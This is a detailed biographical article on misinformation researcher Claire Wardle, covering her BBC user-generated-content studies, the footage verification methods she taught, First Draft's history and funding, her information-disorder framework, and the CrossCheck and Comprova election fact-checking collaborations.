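# Claire Wardle's career: verification, First Draft, Brown and Cornell

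## Academic training and early work on verifying eyewitness media, 1998–2015

Claire Wardle is a British communication scholar who studies false and misleading information online and how journalists can check what members of the public film and post. She co-founded First Draft, a non-profit that trained journalists in this work, and later taught at Brown and Cornell universities. She measured how newsrooms used the public's footage and taught them how to check it as they came to depend on it.

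Wardle graduated from Hull University in 1998 with a first-class degree in American Studies. She told the Thouron Award, which sends British graduates to the University of Pennsylvania, that she had wanted to continue her studies in the United States but had no idea how to pay for them until she saw its small advertisement in the *Guardian*. She finished a master's degree in political science at Pennsylvania in 2000. She had also taken communication courses there to understand elections and persuasion, and she stayed to complete a doctorate in communication in 2004. She lectured at Cardiff University's School of Journalism, Media and Cultural Studies from 2004 to 2009.

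Several of the early articles listed in Wardle's *Curriculum Vitae* concern press coverage of crime, often in the two countries where she had studied. One, from 2003, compared newspaper coverage of the trials of the "Unabomber" and the "Nail Bomber". *Monsters and angels* (2007) examined visual coverage of child murders in American and British newspapers between 1930 and 2000. In her later work, she still studied news pictures, but focused on those taken by people other than press photographers.

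### User-generated content at the BBC

Newsrooms call photos, video, audio and text from the public user-generated content, or UGC. Eyewitness media is a narrower term for what someone recorded while present at a newsworthy event. Bystanders had filmed news before (the best-known footage of President Kennedy's assassination is an amateur's), but never as much as in this period. The turning point for the BBC was the London bombings of July 2005. In the first six hours it received more than 1,000 photographs, 20 pieces of video, 4,000 text messages and 20,000 emails, according to the head of its global news division, quoted in *ugc@thebbc* (Lewis, Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues, 2008). The BBC's news website had received about 300 emails on an average day before the attacks, and by 2008 it received around 12,000. The "UGC Hub" that sorted them had grown from a handful of staff to 29.

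*ugc@thebbc* came out of a year-long Cardiff project that Wardle led from August 2007. The BBC and the Arts and Humanities Research Council jointly funded the project. In the blog post *revealed*, one of its BBC sponsors said the award was £90,000.

Five researchers spent 37 days in nine BBC newsrooms, where they watched how journalists used audience material and interviewed 115 of them. The team also spoke to ten senior managers and executives. They recorded almost 106 hours of 13 programmes over five weekdays in February 2008 and counted the requests for audience material and the uses of it. The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed a representative sample of 944 British adults for the team. Another 695 people, mostly reached through the BBC's web pages, filled in an online questionnaire, and 100 joined twelve focus groups.

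The researchers disliked the term UGC, which everyone they asked at the BBC defined differently, so they proposed "audience material" instead. They divided this material into five types: content such as footage, personal experiences and tip-offs; comments; work that people made with BBC training; "networked journalism", which draws on the audience's expertise; and non-news items such as pictures of sunsets. The new name did not catch on, and Wardle was still writing about UGC six years later. The division was useful because people's opinions depended on the type. Focus groups liked breaking-news footage but had little patience with comments from people who had no special knowledge of the subject.

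In the national survey, 72% thought it good that news organisations were using more material from the public, and 56% wanted journalists always to vet it, compared with 67% of the BBC's own contributors. Contributors were not representative of the country. Only 23% of the public had ever sent anything to a news organisation, with 34% of managers and professionals having done so against 12% of manual workers and the unwaged. Presenters nevertheless sometimes read out emails as though they gave the view of the whole audience. Lewis and colleagues did not find the supposed revolution in journalism, since most BBC journalists treated the new material as one more source, to be checked in the old ways.

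The Ipsos MORI figures describe the British public, but the questions were about news organisations in general, not the BBC. The online respondents were self-selected. One working week of flagship programmes is thin evidence about a broadcaster whose use of UGC rises sharply with every big story, and the team warned against generalising from it. The newsroom visits are the strongest evidence because they revealed habits that journalists might not think to mention, but they covered a single, unusually well-staffed organisation. Wardle and Williams published the newsroom research in a peer-reviewed journal as *Beyond user-generated content* (2010). Looking back after only two years, openDemocracy's *user generated content and public service broadcasting* (2010) described the research as already seeming astonishingly out of date.

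### From the inbox to the social web

The BBC's system relied on the public emailing material to a central address, and it became dated as people began posting their pictures on social networks instead. When an airliner came down in the Hudson River in New York in January 2009, a man with about 60 followers posted a photograph on Twitter of the passengers on the wing. Wardle, Dubberley and Brown recalled in *Amateur Footage* five years later that perhaps ten journalists in the world had known how to find that picture, verify it and clear the rights. A newsroom can reply to someone who emails a picture and ask questions, but a picture on a social network may have passed through a dozen accounts, and the person who posted it may never have been near the event.

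Wardle left Cardiff that year to design a social media training programme for BBC News, expecting a short break. She stayed until 2012 as a full-time consultant, running a course across the organisation on verifying social media posts, and went on to train other newsrooms and UN agencies.

She then spent about a year at Storyful, a Dublin company that finds and verifies social media footage for newsrooms. Its founder, Mark Little, a former foreign correspondent for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, had followed the 2009 Iranian protests through Twitter and YouTube but struggled to know what to trust. Wardle's CV lists her title at Storyful as Director of News Partnerships, while the DataJournalism website's profile, *Claire Wardle*, lists it as Director of News Services. By her own account, she worked there with a small team of journalists on new verification methods.

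### How to verify a piece of footage

Verification means checking who made a piece of online content, when and where, and whether it shows what people claim. Wardle set out the method in "Verifying User-Generated Content", a chapter of the *Verification Handbook*, which the European Journalism Centre published in January 2014 for journalists and aid workers. Poynter (2014), the American journalism institute, thought the handbook's most important parts were the non-technical ones, about the habit of asking questions when others do not. Wardle starts from that habit. She advises readers to assume an item is false, then try to establish whether it is the original, who uploaded it, and when and where it was made.

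Journalists verifying a picture or video look for the original first because so much of what circulates is a copy. Deliberate hoaxes are rare. More often, someone trying to help shares an old picture under a new label, or downloads a video and posts it as their own, which journalists call a "scrape". A reverse image search, which finds earlier appearances of a picture, will expose many of these. For example, a photograph that was online last year cannot show today's typhoon. Scrapes can mislead other people besides reporters. When the US Senate Intelligence Committee released a playlist of 13 videos about the 2013 chemical attack in East Ghouta, Syria, several came from a channel that regularly republished other people's footage, and a Storyful journalist had to trace the originals.

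The journalist next tries to reach the person who filmed the footage. Usernames, linked websites, friends and earlier posts can lead to a real name and a telephone number. The journalist then asks where the person stood, what they could see and what camera they used, and compares the answers with the data stored in a digital photograph. People who did not film the footage often admit it at this point.

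The date of footage is one of the hardest things to verify. Some activists hold up that day's newspaper, which proves only that the footage is no older than the paper. Weather records help, since a dry street is unlikely on a day of heavy rain. The upload date can mislead because YouTube stamped videos in US Pacific time, so a clip uploaded from Damascus at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday would carry Monday's date and seem to predate the event it showed. To confirm the location, checkers match a minaret, a road sign or a line of hills against maps and satellite images. This works badly where shelling has changed the streets since the images were taken.

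The steps on corroboration and permission come from the handbook's checklist by Craig Silverman and Rina Tsubaki, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network republished as *A Guide to Verifying Digital Content in Emergencies*. The guide tells checkers to compare the source's account with other footage and reports, and to ask for pictures taken just before and after the one they are checking. The newsroom must get permission from whoever made the material. It should explain how it will use the material, ask how the person wants to be credited, and consider whether publishing their real name would put them in danger.

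Storyful used these steps after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, when a video appeared on YouTube, apparently filmed by a runner as the second bomb went off ahead of her. Browne recounts in *Verifying a Key Boston Bombing Video* that the team first checked the location. A local journalist they already knew had posted a photograph of the blast, tagged to Boylston Street. Google's street-level images matched both the photograph and the runner's view, and some of the same athletes appeared in the photograph and the video.

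Finding the source took longer. The YouTube account had an obscure username and no personal details. Searching for the video's unique code led to a Twitter user with a similar name, who described the footage as her mother's view of the explosion. The same username appeared on another site with a real name, and the marathon's public list of entrants included only one runner with that surname. She was recorded at the 40-kilometre mark at 2:38 p.m. but had no finishing time. At her pace of about ten minutes a mile, she would have been almost at the line by 2:50, when the bombs exploded. A relative's public posts linked the family to the race, and a telephone directory listed a number. The runner confirmed that she had filmed the video and let news organisations use it. The uploader was not the owner, which is why a newsroom should not take permission from whoever posted the clip.

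All this took about ten minutes with free tools. It was also an easy case, because the organisers had timed every runner, the street was mapped, and the witness answered her telephone. Wardle admits that such searches can leave a journalist feeling like a stalker. She also insists that the checks seldom all give clear answers, so verification is a process and the decision to publish remains an editor's judgement. A folding guide to eyewitness video from First Draft (2015) applied that idea by grading the answer at each step in traffic-light colours, because full confidence is rarely possible. By the time *Verifying Online Information* (Urbani, 2019) was published, First Draft had added a fifth heading, motivation, to Wardle's four.

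### What broadcasters did in practice

Wardle's next large study tested how newsrooms behaved. She, Sam Dubberley, a former head of the Eurovision News Exchange, and Pete Brown, a Cardiff-trained researcher, carried it out for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which published *Amateur Footage* in 2014. They picked eight international 24-hour news channels, among them BBC World, CNN International and Al Jazeera's Arabic and English services, and recorded eight hours a day of each for three weeks from 25 November 2013. Power cuts and failed streams cost them some of it, leaving 1,164 hours. They also examined 2,254 web pages from five of the days, and interviewed 64 editors, managers and journalists at 38 organisations in 24 countries. (Other passages of the report give 2,554 pages and 40 organisations.)

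Wardle and colleagues found 2,115 uses of user-generated content on television, 40% of them about the war in Syria, where few foreign reporters could work. For other stories, broadcasters mostly used it when they lacked professional pictures. When a helicopter crashed in Glasgow late on a Friday night, BBC World filled 35 minutes of airtime over three hours with four Twitter photographs and a 13-second video. It used them less once professional pictures arrived. The researchers report a daily average of 11 items per channel, excluding Al Jazeera Arabic, which used about 51. But their totals for the other seven channels, 1,858 items over 21 days, give an average closer to 13.

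The figures on honesty towards the audience drew attention. The channels did not label or describe 72% of the UGC as user-generated, and only 16% of the UGC on television carried an on-screen credit.

These percentages do not describe television news in general, because the team chose rolling international channels, expecting national bulletins to use less UGC. The three weeks studied were also not typical of a year, since they included a war and a helicopter crash. Most of the material had no label, so the researchers had to identify it by finding the same clip online or, at times, by judging whether the camerawork looked amateur. They reached 95% agreement in trials, but coders who agree can still make the same mistakes. If they missed unlabelled amateur clips that looked professional, the true unlabelled share was above 72%. Mistaking professional footage for amateur would have inflated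 the figure.

Recordings cannot show whether anyone checked a clip before it was broadcast, so the study relies on interviews for that. The team found interviewees largely through two industry conferences and their own contacts, so the interviews can reveal problems but not how common they were. One senior editor said of verification, "It's always an afterthought." Very few interviewees could describe a specific technical check, and those who decided what went on air tended to know the least and rely most on instinct. Many newsrooms left verification to news agencies. Staff at some told the researchers that they did not use user-generated content at all, unaware that their agency pictures included it. Reporters who found footage themselves would ask the uploader for permission to use it without asking whether that person had filmed it, which was a mistake for both copyright and verification.

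### The people who do the filming

By the time the study came out, Wardle had moved to Geneva to work on social media for UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Her CV lists her title as Head of Social Media, while the World Economic Forum's *Claire Wardle* lists it as Senior Social Media Officer. She held the post for about fifteen months.

With Dubberley and Brown, she had meanwhile founded Eyewitness Media Hub, a non-profit concerned with both witnesses and newsrooms. Their follow-up study, published as First Draft's *A Global Study of Eyewitness Media in Online Newspaper Sites*, applied the Tow method to eight popular newspaper websites over 21 days. The researchers also contacted some of the people whose pictures had appeared to ask about permission, credit and context. In the broadcast study, they had examined these issues only from the newsroom's side.

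In 2015 Wardle returned to the United States as the Tow Center's research director. By then she had become more concerned about witnesses. A new coalition called First Draft was launching a website meant to gather training in verification and ethics in one place. At the launch, Wardle told WAN-IFRA, the news publishers' association, that many witnesses do not know what it means to have their names appear in a Google search, or to share video of a dead person before the family has heard. The man who filmed the killing of a police officer during the January 2015 *Charlie Hebdo* attack in Paris came to regret posting the video, and many news organisations still ran it in full.

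## How First Draft was founded, funded, housed and closed, 2015–2022

The idea for First Draft came from Google. In April 2015 Steve Grove and Olivia Ma of Google News Lab, the company's unit for working with journalists, brought verification specialists together in New York and proposed a coalition. First Draft thanked them for that meeting in a 2017 post, and in its farewell thread on Twitter it also credited them with the name.

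Google announced the First Draft coalition on 18 June 2015 along with two other projects, a feed of verified YouTube videos and a human rights video lab (Ingram, 2015, *Google News Lab launches three new projects focused on crowd-sourced journalism*). Storyful and Eyewitness Media Hub were members. The other six were Bellingcat, which investigated conflicts through public photos and video; Emergent, which tracked rumours; Meedan, which built software for checking content; Verification Junkie, which kept a directory of tools; Reported.ly, which published news online; and Dig Deeper, which advised newsrooms. WAN-IFRA counted nine members because it included Google News Lab.

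The coalition's website opened on 23 November. Mandy Jenkins of Storyful told Poynter (2015) that her company differed from most of the other members but had turned out to share many of their problems, including language barriers, closed social networks and the effect of distressing footage on the staff who had to watch it.

### Wardle's part in the founding

Wardle co-founded First Draft through Eyewitness Media Hub but did not yet work for it. Reports on the new website described her as the Tow Center's research director, while First Draft's managing editor, Alastair Reid, spoke for the site. Jenni Sargent, another of the Hub's founders, became First Draft's first managing director. Wardle joined the staff about eighteen months after the coalition began. In *Claire Wardle joins First Draft full time*, a post from late 2016, she said she was leaving the Tow Center to build a research agenda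 and set First Draft up as an American non-profit. Meedan would employ her in the meantime.

That move probably explains why some later accounts misdate the founding. According to the Thouron Award's alumni profile, Wardle left Columbia to co-found First Draft in response to the misinformation around the 2016 US election. By then the coalition was well over a year old, and reporters had covered both its announcement and its website. First Draft itself once gave July 2016 as its starting date, in the same post in which it thanked Google for the April 2015 meeting. But the election did change the work. In 2015 the members talked mostly about eyewitness footage, and by the end of 2016 Wardle described her subject as "trust and truth in the digital age".

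Wardle's title at First Draft changed several times, so the Thouron Award's statement that she ran it for six years is too simple. Tinworth (2017), in *Defining the real forms of Fake News*, called her its research director in February 2017. By October she was leading the organisation, and her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Dr. Claire Wardle*, listed her as "co-founder and leader". Poynter (2019) described her as a former director who was now executive chair of the board and was working on a misinformation project with TED, the conference organisation. The Online News Association's profile, last edited in December 2020, lists her as US director. She signed the closing letter of June 2022 as executive director.

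### From partner network to Harvard

In September 2016 First Draft launched its Partner Network, which brought Facebook, Twitter and YouTube into discussions with newsrooms and human rights groups. Wardle argued for it mainly because journalists were wasting effort on duplicate work. Hundreds of them were verifying the same video, she said, when they could have been finding out why the event had happened. Hundreds were also contacting the same eyewitness, and the public had begun to call them vultures. She wanted newsrooms to share their debunks, and she did not think the social networks could solve the problem alone.

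More than 80 partners had joined by the end of the year. By October 2017 First Draft counted 82 core partners, 45 academic partners and seven technology companies, but had only four full-time employees. By then it had launched sites in Arabic, French, German and Spanish, and published handbooks on social media sources, copyright and trauma. It had also developed CrossCheck, in which rival newsrooms jointly signed debunks, for the 2017 French presidential election.

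That month First Draft moved to the Shorenstein Center, which studies the media and politics, at Harvard's Kennedy School. Wardle said in Nieman Lab's *The scale of misinformation online is global* (2017) that an organisation run from a living room could not have grown in the same way. Harvard offered researchers, graduate students and a famous name. She also wanted to stop setting up newsrooms that trained people for five to ten weeks around an election and then disbanded. She planned to run a monitoring hub for the five months before the 2018 US midterms and, if it worked, to expand it globally in 2019.

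First Draft had left Harvard by February 2019. Wardle told Poynter she had not understood that the move there was, "in startup terms", an acquisition. She had expected to keep First Draft's name, since Harvard had no brand in debunking, but the university gave her a Harvard telephone number and email address and expected her to use a title that included the Shorenstein Center. She said that in autumn 2018 it was moving to drop the First Draft name altogether. New programmes had to pass a university ethics process that could take months, and her colleagues at a school of government did not share the professional norms that journalists take for granted.

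Nearly all the detail about the dispute comes from Wardle, who said there had been "nothing malicious" on Harvard's side. In its only statement to Poynter, the Shorenstein Center confirmed that First Draft was independent again and praised its work but gave no reason for the split.

Poynter contrasted First Draft with FactCheck.org, which had spent 15 years at the University of Pennsylvania, and noted that the university had created FactCheck.org. That difference may matter less than it seems. Russell Skelton, the director of RMIT ABC Fact Check in Melbourne, commented on the article that his unit had moved to a university from the ABC, a public broadcaster, and had gained secure funding and full editorial independence. Wardle advised others to settle what would change before joining a university, but did not advise them against joining one.

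First Draft used new funding to open offices in New York and London in January 2019 and advertised 12 jobs. It also had a university host again, with its Sydney team based at the University of Technology Sydney from 2019 to the end of 2022, according to the Centre for Media Transition's *First Draft*.

### Who paid

Google was a founding member and a funder. The Credibility Coalition's *Google DNI* lists First Draft among the projects that received money from the company's Digital News Initiative. Foundations paid for other parts of the work. The Rita Allen Foundation's *First Draft News* describes a planning grant for governance and staffing, intended to help First Draft find independent funding while it was still a sponsored project of Meedan. The Knight Prototype Fund supported research on First Draft's verification newsroom with Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University. First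 Draft said the Craig Newmark Philanthropic Fund and the News Integrity Initiative paid for staff positions. LittleSis, a database of links between organisations and their donors, also lists the Ford Foundation, the Democracy Fund, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism and the Bernard and Anne Spitzer Charitable Trust as funders.

None of these listings gives an amount, so the technology companies' share of the budget is unknown. The line between company and foundation money is also not always clear. Columbia Journalism Review's *The platform patrons* (2018) listed the News Integrity Initiative, based at the City University of New York, among the projects Facebook had put money into. Some of the money First Draft received from the initiative may therefore have come from Facebook.

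*The platform patrons* criticised this kind of funding in general. Google and Facebook compete with news organisations for audiences and advertising, so their support, the Columbia Journalism Review argued, "can't be disentangled from their conflicted interests". That concern applies with some force to First Draft, because it advised newsrooms on false content on its partners' and funders' platforms.

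Six months earlier, without being asked about this criticism, Wardle had told Nieman Lab that good relations with people inside the companies made First Draft's work better informed and allowed honest conversations about what should change. She also said that an organisation without "any skin in the game" should broker talks between platforms, journalists and lawmakers. If she meant First Draft, as the context suggests, her description was hard to reconcile with Google's role as one of its founders.

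The same interview gives mixed evidence on whether the money affected her views. She asked how society could support the platforms with a problem she thought few had seen coming, a gentler line than many journalists were taking. She also called for more openness about how the platforms were pushing some content down in their rankings. Neither remark shows what she would have said without the funding. By 2023 she wanted a different model, and in *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she described a permanent global body to monitor information, which a taskforce she had chaired had proposed. Central funding would make it independent of governments and technology companies.

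### Seven types of misleading content

Wardle spent much of 2017 trying to replace the phrase "fake news". Much of the material that worried her did not look like news, and most of it was not fake. It was often a genuine picture or quotation taken out of context. Politicians had also begun using the phrase against journalists. She told Nieman Lab that the phrase felt like a swear word and that she refused to say it.

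In February 2017 she published her first alternative, a typology based on a list she had made during the US election, in First Draft's *Fake news. It's complicated*. The descriptions below follow her later explanation in *The Age of Information Disorder*, a chapter for journalists.

| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Satire or parody | Jokes that people may take for fact once they lose their original setting |
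| False connection | Sensational headlines that do not match the article |
| Misleading content | Selective quotations, cropped photographs, or statistics without their background |
| False context | Genuine pictures or articles that people share again as new |
| Imposter content | False material under a trusted name or logo |
| Manipulated content | Genuine material that someone has altered |
| Fabricated content | Wholly invented material, including deepfakes, in which AI makes people appear to say or do things they never did |

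Alongside the types, she listed eight motives that begin with P, including poor journalism, parody, profit and propaganda. Four of the eight came from Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat. Wardle hoped that mapping the motives against the types would show which motives tend to produce which content.

Many people objected to including satire. Wardle admitted she had struggled with it, but replied that people who spread disinformation often label it satire so that fact-checkers will leave it alone. Even honest satire can mislead in a Facebook feed, where a reader may not recognise the site it came from.

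In the 2017 article, Wardle placed the types on a scale that "loosely measures the intent to deceive". But false context, which she considered the most common type, often comes from people who believe that an old photograph shows today's event, so a picture's type does not show whether the person sharing it meant to deceive. In her later chapter, she accepted that the typology does not deal with intent and used a second framework for that.

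### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

The second framework came from a report that the Council of Europe commissioned from Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, a writer and researcher. According to Machet (2018), in *Council of Europe's report clarifies concepts and identifies strategies to tackle disinformation*, it appeared on 31 October 2017. In *Information Disorder*, Wardle and Derakhshan (2017) ask whether an item is false and whether someone means it to cause harm.

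Misinformation is false information that someone shares without meaning harm, such as an old photograph posted during a breaking story by someone who believes it is new. Disinformation is false information that someone creates or shares to harm a person, group, organisation or country. In May 2019, somebody slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she sounded drunk. If the aim was to damage her, the video was disinformation. A viewer who believed it and passed on the same video to warn friends was spreading misinformation. Malinformation is genuine material that someone uses to cause harm. Wardle's example is the leak of emails that Russian agents had hacked from the Democratic National Committee and Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016.

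The definition of disinformation had changed since February, when Wardle had described it as the deliberate creation and sharing of information known to be false. Lying and wanting to cause harm usually go together, but a person who invents political stories to earn advertising money may not care whether the stories hurt anyone. *Information disorder*, an extract from a later First Draft guide by Wardle, addresses such cases by including money among the motives for disinformation, while still defining it as designed to cause harm.

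The guide also makes it less clear what counts as malinformation. Wardle observed that people were increasingly reframing genuine content to mislead, partly because the platforms had become better at catching outright fakes. She classed much of this as malinformation. But a real photograph with a false caption is misinformation or disinformation under the original definitions, because the caption is a false claim.

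Scholars have focused their objections on intent. According to a research review by the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, intent is very hard to establish. Researchers can interview people or run experiments, but they usually have only the post to go on. The review also covers media researcher Caroline Jack's argument that definitions based on intent favour deceivers. Professional codes and the risk of legal action make journalists and social scientists hesitant to accuse anyone of lying, while the people spreading falsehoods have no such restraint.

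Irony makes this harder still. In 2019 the Chicago Cubs banned a fan who appeared to flash an "OK" hand sign behind a Black television commentator. Users of the message board 4chan had started a hoax that the sign meant white supremacy, and some avowed white supremacists had then adopted it. Anyone making the gesture could therefore claim or deny that meaning.

The philosopher Don Fallis offers one way around the problem by defining disinformation as misleading information whose function is to mislead. This would include a conspiracy theory that benefits its source, even if nobody can prove the source lied. The review recommends discussing misinformation and disinformation together unless the details of a case are known, but it keeps deliberate effort in its own provisional definition of disinformation, which suggests that the idea is hard to give up.

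Later researchers have often kept the three terms but loosened their definitions. *Risk Communication and Infodemic Misframing in Legionella spp. Environmental Surveillance*, a study of media coverage of the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, sorts false items by whether there is strong evidence of fabrication, without judging the author's intent. *Online COVID-19 Misinformation and Infodemic Governance During the Peak Pandemic Period*, a review of 100 studies, draws on Wardle's framework but warns against treating its categories as verdicts on individual users. The terms also remain common in policy. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a report on regulation around the world, uses all three and credits the 2017 framework with making "misinformation" and "disinformation" prominent, though it notes that the ideas are older.

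Wardle went further than most of her critics in her 2023 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, where she called the three terms misinformation, disinformation and malinformation an "overly simple, tidy framework I no longer find useful". Her example was "Lynda", an invented character based on people Wardle follows online. Lynda believes that vaccines are dangerous. She reads studies and package inserts, watches regulatory hearings, and posts accurate extracts, such as a scientist's remark that more research is needed, to support a false story about vaccines. She checks her material, so she is not carelessly passing on errors, and she wants to protect people rather than harm them, so neither disinformation nor malinformation fits.

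This objection differs from the one about evidence, because even a researcher who knew exactly what Lynda intended could not place her under one of the three terms. Wardle concluded that researchers should spend less time labelling single posts and more time on the larger stories that posts build up over months. The three terms can still describe a hacked email or a doctored video reasonably well, but they are much less useful for explaining why someone like Lynda has an audience.

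### Closure

Wardle (2022) announced in *Update from First Draft Executive Director Claire Wardle* on 14 June 2022 that First Draft was closing and that its mission would continue at the new Information Futures Lab at Brown University's School of Public Health. She said she was making the change because the problems had changed since 2015 and Brown offered resources and the chance to work across disciplines. She argued that public health was a suitable home because the same tactics and people turned up in false claims about vaccines, elections and gun violence. She had joined the school as a professor of practice in 2021.

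Wardle gave no financial reason for closing First Draft. She welcomed an "infusion of resources", which suggests that money was part of Brown's appeal, but neither she nor the Centre for Media Transition, which also recorded the closure, mentioned a deficit or a lost grant. It is therefore unclear whether First Draft could have continued on its own.

In the letter, Wardle also said that First Draft had run misinformation projects in almost 20 elections, trained more than 10,000 journalists, public health professionals and community leaders, and worked in 60 countries and nine languages. She did not explain how she had counted these, or whether the training figure included short webinars as well as long courses. The figure of almost 100 staff appears to cover everyone who had ever worked there, since she added that many had gone on to other jobs.

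Brown took over First Draft's mission and some of its staff. Wardle described the lab's team as spread across the United States and Sydney, and did not say what would happen to the staff in London. The Australian group stayed at the University of Technology Sydney as an official partner of the lab. CrossCheck's method was already in use elsewhere, including at Comprova, a coalition of 42 newsrooms in Brazil. First Draft arranged for the Internet Archive to preserve its website and hoped to release many of its training materials under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. The archived pages now carry a notice that the Internet Archive will host them permanently.

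## First Draft's election collaborations in France and Brazil

On US presidential election day in November 2016, First Draft helped the investigative newsroom ProPublica run Electionland, a project that tracked social media reports of voting problems. More than 600 journalism students and 400 reporters across the country took part, and another 150 journalists worked from a hub in New York. Jenni Sargent, First Draft's managing director, then adapted the idea to false claims about elections. On 6 January 2017 she met more than 40 French journalists in Paris for four hours. According to *CrossCheck France*, the project's own entry for the Online Journalism Awards, the journalists doubted they could collaborate on a story as big as a presidential election but agreed in principle. The resulting project, CrossCheck, went live on 27 February.

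Wardle has consistently credited the design to Sargent. She called it Sargent's "brainchild" in her foreword to the French evaluation, *The Impact of CrossCheck on Journalists & the Audience* (Smyrnaios, Chauvet and Marty, 2017). Wardle, then First Draft's director of research and strategy, spoke publicly for the project and looked for ways to test whether it worked. In Brazil a year later, she also recruited and trained newsrooms.

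### From rumour to signed debunk

CrossCheck learned of rumours from readers, who sent more than 600 questions through a form on its website. Its young project editors also searched social networks for rumours, using software that showed how widely people were sharing a post and predicted how much attention it would get in the next 24 hours. The editors then judged whether each claim concerned the election and had spread far enough to need an answer.

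If it had, they opened a shared online record. Reporters from whichever newsrooms had the time or expertise filled in who had made the item, when and why, following the verification steps that First Draft taught. One of them then asked the other newsrooms to review the evidence. On 28 April, for example, a *Le Monde* journalist asked for a "crosscheck" on whether the presidential candidate Emmanuel Macron planned to abolish family allowances.

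Newsrooms that agreed with the verification work added their logos. Once at least two had done so, an editor wrote a summary and the news agency AFP gave it a final review. CrossCheck published the result in French and English with the logos, the verification steps and a label such as "false" or "insufficient evidence". Partners could republish it with credit but didn't have to.

A newsroom that added its logo to a competitor's work took some responsibility for it, and participants told Smyrnaios and colleagues that a mistake by one newsroom would have damaged them all. This made them careful but slow. Approval could take several hours when reporters had other work.

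### When to leave a rumour alone

A debunk can introduce a rumour to people who would not otherwise have heard it. In Nieman Lab's *The French election is over* (2017), Wardle explained that if CrossCheck answered a story still confined to a few niche Facebook groups, it would be "giving it oxygen", but if it waited too long, people would already believe the story. Participants called the decision not to answer "strategic silence".

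The CrossCheck partners never agreed on how many shares justified a debunk. Satire was especially difficult because a joke obvious to some readers could still mislead many of the people sharing it. Early debunks used the false picture as their main image. Social networks displayed that picture whenever someone shared the link, so CrossCheck was itself spreading the fakes. AFP designed a replacement card that clearly marked the story as false.

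Some people thought that about 60 debunks were too few for two months' work. Wardle replied that she had expected perhaps ten, and that part of the job was to avoid amplifying rumours. She told WAN-IFRA that newsrooms concentrated on debunking and should spend more time learning to monitor where disinformation starts and how it moves between networks.

Careful selection could not make the coverage politically balanced, because most of the false stories targeted Macron. He was the subject of 35.5% of readers' questions, compared with 8.2% for his far-right opponent, Marine Le Pen. Journalists worried that if they debunked rumours in proportion, they would seem to be defending Macron.

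### What the French evaluation found

Over ten weeks, 33 newsrooms took part and CrossCheck published 67 debunks, about one a day. Partners also published 276 articles of their own. The award entry gives 37 newsrooms and 64 debunks, but the higher newsroom figure probably includes other organisations. CrossCheck did not have to issue any corrections, a good record for work done at that speed, although this shows only that nobody established an error.

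First Draft commissioned the evaluation from three researchers, including Sophie Chauvet, a former CrossCheck project editor. They interviewed 16 participants in June 2017, a few weeks after the project ended. Most were journalists, but four were student editors and one was David Dieudonné of Google News Lab, which had funded CrossCheck and helped arrange the Paris meeting. The researchers also received 29 responses to a 50-question reader survey, interviewed seven more readers, and analysed comments, tweets and press articles.

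The journalists were enthusiastic. Even experienced fact-checkers said they had learned from watching how others worked, and several thought showing their evidence to competitors had improved it. Some had feared that other newsrooms would publish the results without doing any of the work. One said this fear proved "completely false", because local newsrooms contributed when a rumour concerned their area.

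Readers said the number of outlets made CrossCheck seem more independent and credible. Many said they had learned to look at sources and to be wary of emotional headlines. Some read only the label and trusted it. A few claimed that the debunks had helped them change other people's votes, but the researchers could not check this. But one respondent said, "CrossCheck has taught me to distrust everything".

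The journalists' accounts are useful evidence of how the collaboration worked, although people proud of a project may remember it favorably. The reader findings are much weaker. Everyone in the sample was at least 35, had already sent CrossCheck a question or commented on its Facebook page, and had then agreed to discuss it at length. Their answers show what some committed users liked, but little about the hundreds of thousands who visited the site or saw a post in passing.

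### Weaker take-up in Britain and Germany

First Draft tried to repeat the project twice that year, with less success. For the British general election in June, it worked with the fact-checking charity Full Fact. Seven journalists in one room looked for misleading content and sent newsrooms a daily newsletter. A similar temporary newsroom covered the German election in September.

Smyrnaios and colleagues reported that it was harder to get newsrooms to collaborate on these projects. They suggested that France had been unusual because journalists there had just watched the American election and feared a repeat. The short notice may also have helped, since it gave senior editors less time to refuse.

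But newsrooms also had different roles in the projects. Wardle later wrote of the British and German projects that First Draft "struggled to call them collaborative", because newsrooms passively received alerts as they would from a news agency. The weaker take-up therefore does not show that British and German newsrooms would have rejected the French method.

### Comprova in Brazil

Wardle wanted to know whether the French results, which seemed to her "too good to be true", would hold elsewhere. Brazil was due to elect a president in October 2018, and many Brazilians shared political material on WhatsApp, an encrypted messaging service that outsiders cannot search. First Draft had almost no contacts in the country. In November 2017 Wardle suggested a Brazilian collaboration at a conference in Rio de Janeiro, then presented the idea to eight senior editors at Google's office in São Paulo,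 two of whom showed interest.

Persuading the rest took eight months and five trips, according to *An Evaluation of the Impact of a Collaborative Journalism Project* (Dias, Pimenta and colleagues, 2019). Abraji, the Brazilian Association of Investigative Journalism, agreed to lead the project. To build trust in one another, editors spent two and a half days together at a former coffee plantation, with late-night karaoke. Wardle ran a five-hour training session for more than 40 journalists in June. Google and Facebook supported the project, and 12 newsrooms received grants so they could spare staff.

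The project, Comprova, brought together 24 newsrooms and published 146 reports in the 12 weeks to 28 October. It checked only user-generated content about the presidential race and left politicians' statements to other fact-checkers. To be checked, an item had to be spreading widely and pose a significant risk to public debate. Three newsrooms had to approve each report before publication, and if one asked for changes, the text went back to the shared document. Reporters received no bylines, which Wardle described as a precaution against online attacks in CJR's *As Brazil fights election misinformation, fact-checking sites work overtime* (2018).

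The final review could improve a report. In September three newsrooms found that the supposed army trucks in a motorcade for Jair Bolsonaro, the far-right candidate, belonged to a tourism company that had bought them second-hand. The draft headline still called them "Army trucks", in quotation marks. A journalist who had not worked on the story objected, and the published headline said that the trucks did not belong to the army.

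Comprova also dropped about 50 investigations because it could not find strong enough evidence. In one, a woman in a viral video said she was related to the candidate Ciro Gomes and that her whole family was voting for Bolsonaro. The Gomes campaign denied the relationship but offered no proof. The reporters decided that an "inconclusive" verdict would only give the claim more attention.

### The statistical case against the voting machines

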